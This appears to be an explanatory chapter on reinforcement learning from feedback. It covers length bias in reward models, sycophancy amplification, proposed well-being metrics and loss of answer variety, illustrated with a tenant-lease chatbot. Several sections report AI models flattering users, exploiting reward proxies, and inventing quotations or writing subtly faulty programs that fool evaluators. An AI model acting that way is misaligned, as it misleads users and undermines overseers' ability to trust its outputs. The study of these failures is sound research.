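David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want training to rely much more on the consequences of a system's actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its effects, because a system trained that way can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They would base rewards on signals from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant. People can also supply these signals by reporting effects they have experienced, such as how a cake tasted, rather than judging the recipe.

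Their examples of success include AlphaZero and AlphaProof. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more. Because both systems could check their results quickly and exactly, their success doesn't show that learning from results also works when the results take a year to appear and have many causes.

Someone also has to choose which consequence to reward. The tenant's total housing costs are easy to measure, but a chatbot rewarded for lowering them might recommend a damp flat far from work. To address this problem, Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine signals to suit the user's stated goal, and that the user's satisfaction could then correct the combination. This makes the reward adjustable, but it also makes it depend on satisfaction again. If users report their satisfaction before the consequences are clear, the chatbot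 can again earn reward by raising their hopes.

A reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that this kind of learning will matter but rejects the suggestion that its designers know even roughly how to make powerful systems follow human commands or care about human welfare. The reply is mainly about future systems that rely far more on reinforcement learning than o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI.

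### Measuring well-being over time

Return visits are the easiest late consequence for a company to record, but they are ambiguous. A tenant may come back every week because the advice was good, or because they no longer trust themselves to answer a landlord's email. Another tenant may never return because the first answer solved the problem, which counts as a failure when retention is the measure.

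*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people readily followed personal advice from AI without their well-being improving, and sycophantic models increased dependence. The paper proposes that companies offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users who opt in would answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. Studies of the mode could use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures several aspects of flourishing. Developers would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them.

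One paper describes three kinds of training signal, from least to most expensive. The first scores a single reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. The second uses a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third compares whole series of conversations and favors those that end in less regret. In one of the paper's examples, a person keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply each time, but weeks of it can delay an honest look at the situation, and rating any single reply would miss this effect.

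Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups are noisy and intrude on privacy, but they reply that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives, and nobody audits those effects. Because a mode that pushes back could be paternalistic, they argue that users should choose it, see brief reasons for any disagreement and be able to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people.

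No experiment has tested the proposal yet. Outside causes are a serious problem for the broader questionnaires, since a new relationship or an illness could change the tenant's life satisfaction far more than a break clause would. Asking whether the tenant regrets signing the lease would give the developer a more useful signal.

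## Testing what the model learned from the reward

Every reward discussed so far, from word overlap to a tenant's regret, is a proxy. A rising score doesn't show which part of the proxy the model has learned. Suppose the lawyers preferred lease answers that explained the break clause well, and those answers were also longer, more confident and kinder about the tenant's plans. The reward model may have learned to reward any of these features, and training may then have increased any of them. A developer can test one feature at a time to find out which ones the model learned.

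### The cue test

The test has four steps:

1. Name a cue that the reward may favour, and decide how to measure it.
2. Build pairs of answers that differ only in that cue.
3. Have the reward score both answers in each pair, and have people choose between them.
4. Train the model, then compare its own answers before and after. Record the cue, correctness and a few other cues.

Some cues are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Agreement with the user is harder to measure and usually requires a human or model judge.

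Building the pairs is also tricky, because a language model that pads an answer may correct its grammar too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having a language model rewrite every answer to add the cue, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, since accidental improvements should appear in both.

They tested length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, with 100 questions for each and three human votes on every pair. For each cue they calculated how often a reward model gave the higher score to the version with more of the cue, and how often its choice differed from the human majority's. A developer needs both figures. If the reward model picks the padded lease answer in 60 of 100 pairs and people pick it in 40, they disagree on at least 20 pairs and possibly on all 100.

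The four reward models picked the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, and people disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs, so people mostly preferred lists too. With sycophancy, people and reward models picked the flattering answer at similar rates but often for different questions, so they disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across the five cues. Part of that must be noise, since a majority of three voters can easily change with different voters.

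Passing the first three steps doesn't guarantee a good result in the fourth. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward model's score:

$$R = R_{\text{rm}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

With λ at 8, every extra 100 tokens cost 8 points. The results were:

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
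|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made answers shorter, so a developer who measured only length would have seen no problem. But it also discouraged caveats, because they take up words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a standard exam wouldn't have revealed the damage either. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the decline.

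Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful fix from one that has moved the problem to another cue, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because the outcome depends on which answers the policy is likely to write, and a fixed set doesn't contain that information. They recommend trying a corrected reward on at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. They surveyed 30 papers on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had worked.

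### Length and format

Some of the early gains from RLHF came largely from longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets, then grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared those from before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, a set of general questions with human votes, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens and the average reward rose by 0.82. Among answers of similar length, the reward rose by only 0.02, so about 98% of the gain came from longer answers. Length accounted for 73% of the gain on a set of conversations and 47% on technical questions.

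The researchers then threw away the reward model and rewarded length alone:

$$r = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

With the target L at 156 tokens, the length-only reward was 1 for an answer of 156 tokens and 0.5 for one of 78. Language models, used in place of human judges, preferred the policy trained on this reward to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the conversations, the length-only policy did slightly better than ordinary RLHF, at 64% against 63%.

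Length alone didn't explain the judges' preferences, though. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty pushed the policy towards fuller descriptions by discouraging repetitive filler.

They traced the extra length mainly to the reward model. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but on WebGPT the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Changes to the training algorithm reduced the growth in length but didn't eliminate it. For example, rescaling the reward shortened the average WebGPT answer to 128 tokens, and judges preferred the answers almost as often as before. On the other two datasets, the same change made judges prefer the answers less often.

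Length can also distort the test that a developer uses to check the result. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, has a GPT-4 model compare answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise or to be detailed, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. They corrected for this with a regression:

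$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\text{model} + \text{length} + \text{instruction})$$

The first term represents the model's overall quality, the second the difference in length between its answers and the baseline's, and the third how hard each request is. After the terms are fitted to past results, setting the length term to 0 estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, if a model's other terms add up to −0.4 and length contributes +0.8, it wins 60% of comparisons but has a length-controlled win rate of 40%.

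The correction narrowed the baseline's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The corrected win rate can still be manipulated to some extent. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the length it was told to aim for changed.

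More recent reward models are often biased against long answers instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five of them school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. An older reward model picked the correct answer over the wrong one far more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward long answers, picked it less often when it was long.

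Fein and colleagues' remedy works inside the reward model. They averaged its internal activations for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to get a direction p that stands for length. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every new answer:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 answers, length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five, and average accuracy on mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. An earlier method, which adjusts scores by their overall relationship with length, does worse on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which are the only comparisons used in training. Lamparth and colleagues found that it cut the average correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, however,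 it made the four newer reward models favour short answers, and for three of them the new bias was stronger than the old. A policy trained on these scores would have learned from the new bias.

Removing the direction therefore has stronger empirical support, but only for choosing among finished answers. Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy with it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained the reward models with added pairs in which the rejected answer contained the cue, so that the models would stop treating it as a sign of quality. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already favored lists about as much as people did and the retraining removed that preference.

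### Agreement with the user

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update without establishing how much of the problem came from users' ratings. Two years earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had found signs that human preferences contribute to sycophancy, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user began by tentatively suggesting a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

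To look for the cause of sycophancy, "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as how assertive or truthful each answer was, and fitted a regression to the human choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

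They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a flattering answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each flattering answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, but training also pushes a model toward whatever scores highest.

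The comparison before and after training was less clear. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But it was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining and the imitation of example answers must have contributed. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. So the same reward can increase or reduce a behaviour depending on the model and the method.

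Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when each result should occur. Take a tenant who writes that they can surely leave early without paying, which is false. The starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects them. As in the earlier formula for the best policy, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). The odds of agreeing therefore change by a simple ratio:

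$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over correcting answers}}$$

With β at 0.1, some cases are:

| Agrees before training | Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | Agrees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 54% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.7% |
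| 30% | 0.7 for one answer in ten, 0.3 for the rest | 0.4 | 50% |

The third case shows how much the starting model matters. If the model already knows the law well enough to correct the tenant almost every time, a reward that favours agreement has few agreeing answers to reinforce. In the last case, agreeing answers score only 0.34 on average, less than corrections, but agreement still rises to 50% because the exponential gives so much weight to the few that score 0.7. When training changes the model only slightly, such outliers matter less, and whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher average.

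For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, Shapira and colleagues then instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made it more likely that the chosen answer agreed with the mistake, while on the rest it made agreement less likely.

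They also derived, but didn't test, the smallest deduction that would stop training from increasing agreement. This deduction is 0.1 in the first case in the table, which returns the share to 30%. They point to earlier work that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a score for agreement when choosing among answers, and warn that the model may learn to evade the detector needed to compute such a score.

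All of this assumes that agreement is the thing to count, but a tenant who says that the break clause is expensive is right, and a good answer should agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore graded two things, how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. In three preference datasets, they compared the preferred answer with the other one:

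| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, from visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Much of the gap came from true claims. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, but it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy, because people who share a misconception will tend to vote for it. The datasets differ in too many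 other ways to test this conjecture.

Training could amplify a small gap in the votes. In HH-RLHF pairs where one answer was more agreeable, people chose it 59% of the time. If a reward model turned this into a flat bonus for agreement, the best policy at β = 0.1 would have about 35 times the original odds of agreeing. That figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because real reward models also learn from everything else in an answer and real training stops before reaching the best policy. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined only the votes and didn't train a model on them, so they can't rule out amplification.

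Their second experiment did involve training, with a model judge in place of human votes. They searched a list of 3,602 values and picked 20 that were likely to make a judge reward flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus then wrote one rubric that emphasized it and one that emphasized its opposite. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

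After 1,000 steps of GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% with the emphasized rubrics and 36.93% with the opposite ones, a difference of 2.95 points. The emphasized rubrics raised the rate by about 2 points compared with a neutral rubric. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction and the gap was still growing when training ended, so the effect is real in this setting. But it is small, even though the researchers picked the values to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The result gives developers a reason to check their rubrics for criteria that reward validation regardless of the facts.

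The largest effect appeared without further training, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models the same prompts with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long technical conversation between the profile and the question weakened the effect. The users were synthetic and the prompts were designed to invite flattery, so these figures don't measure how often models agree inappropriately in ordinary use.

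Human feedback only partly explains why models flatter users. Some groups of raters prefer responses that agree with some kinds of false claim, and training can magnify that preference where the starting model is already unsure. But some of this flattery is present before reinforcement learning begins, and some appears only when the chatbot is given a profile of the user. A developer who finds that a chatbot is sycophantic should therefore rerun the same prompts without the profile before changing the reward.

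Users are unlikely to report sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Science, 2026). Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If that holds generally, satisfaction ratings and return visits will both be higher for the more sycophantic model.

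The fixes that work for length work poorly for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with those who were wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining slightly increased disagreement with people on sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Sharma and colleagues had more success by putting a request for truthful answers in front of the conversation given to the reward model, which then selected less sycophantic answers. They tested this only for choosing among answers, so it too is untested in a full training run.

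### Wrong answers that convince people

Raters can't penalize errors they miss, so training on their approval might make errors harder to see without making them rarer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

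The researchers trained the reading model against two different reward models. One had learned from careful judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because the students typically wrote two or three simple tests themselves. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

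| Setting | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from careful judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, the evaluators were wrong more often than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. They hadn't become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The untrained model had already invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model invented quotations and statistics that fitted its argument. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass all the students' tests.

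When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness instead, it improved at the task, and its wrong outputs misled people far less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

This result is disputed, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 reply, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They reran one setting with corrected code and found no support for the original claims. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but challenge whether this experiment shows it happening under ordinary RLHF. Until someone repeats all three settings with corrected code and human evaluators, the table is weak evidence about how large the effect is. The comparison with true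 correctness comes from the same disputed work.

Crowdworkers overlooked more errors in assertive answers in Hosking and colleagues' study, and separate evidence suggests that reward models have learned a similar bias. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, and they picked the correct answer 22.6% less often when it was the hedged one. Removing a direction for hedging, as they did for length, reduced this bias in every reward model. Afterwards, the reward models still favoured unhedged answers on questions they ranked correctly but favoured hedged answers on questions they got wrong, which is the pattern a developer would want.

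Detectors have been less helpful so far. One method, which uses a model's internal activations, had identified bad programs almost perfectly when researchers deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model.

In the lease example, a developer could measure persuasion by having two groups of lawyers judge the model's answers. One group would get three minutes with each answer, and the other would get an afternoon and the whole lease. If approval from the first group rises during training while approval from the second stays flat, the model is learning to sound more convincing without giving better advice.

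### Fewer kinds of answer

Testing answers one at a time can't reveal a loss of variety, because every answer may be good by itself. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own method, which compares averages and so can miss a change that leaves the average where it was. The developer has to collect many answers to the same prompt, sort them by the advice they give, and calculate the chance that two random answers agree:

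$$\text{chance of a match} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

where p_i is the share of answers that give advice i. If 50% of lease answers say to negotiate, 30% say to sign and 20% say to refuse, the chance is 0.38. If training changes the shares to 95%, 4% and 1%, it rises to 0.90.

Such a change could have several causes. The training objective can turn a 73–27 split among raters into odds of 21,000 to 1, even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Over-optimisation can also reduce variety, and the over-optimised policies in Wolf and colleagues' 2025 experiments never recovered the variety they had lost. Sampling settings matter too, because any model repeats itself if it always picks the most probable token. A fair comparison uses the same prompts and settings for every version of the model, and includes a version saved after it learned to imitate example answers but before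 training on the reward.

The reward may add to the narrowing by favouring a familiar style. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and measured how probable ten language models found each of them. To separate a model's own style from text that every model finds easy to predict, they subtracted the typical value for the other models:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median of } s \text{ over the other models}$$

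Here s_m is the average log-probability per byte that model m gives the answer. A high Δs_m means the answer sounds like model m in particular. The average strength of the correlation between Δs_m and the reward was only about 0.1, or about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4–16% of the variation.

Some of these correlations were negative, so the reward models score the style of some language models higher and that of others lower. Fein and colleagues suggest that this is because preference datasets contain many answers from a few popular model families. They tested reward models, not people, so the finding doesn't show that raters prefer familiar writing. They also didn't train a policy, so the bias is a plausible cause of answers becoming more alike, but its effect hasn't been measured. They expect a simple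 correction like the one for length to be hard to find, because style is entangled with content.

Xiao and colleagues' replacement for the KL penalty has more direct support because it brought the trained policy closer to the reward model's split of preferences. For the lease, though, the useful variety is advice that changes with the tenant's circumstances. This is easy to test by telling the model in one prompt that the tenant will stay for six months and in another that they will stay for five years. If the advice about the break clause is the same both times, the model has probably learned a standard answer.
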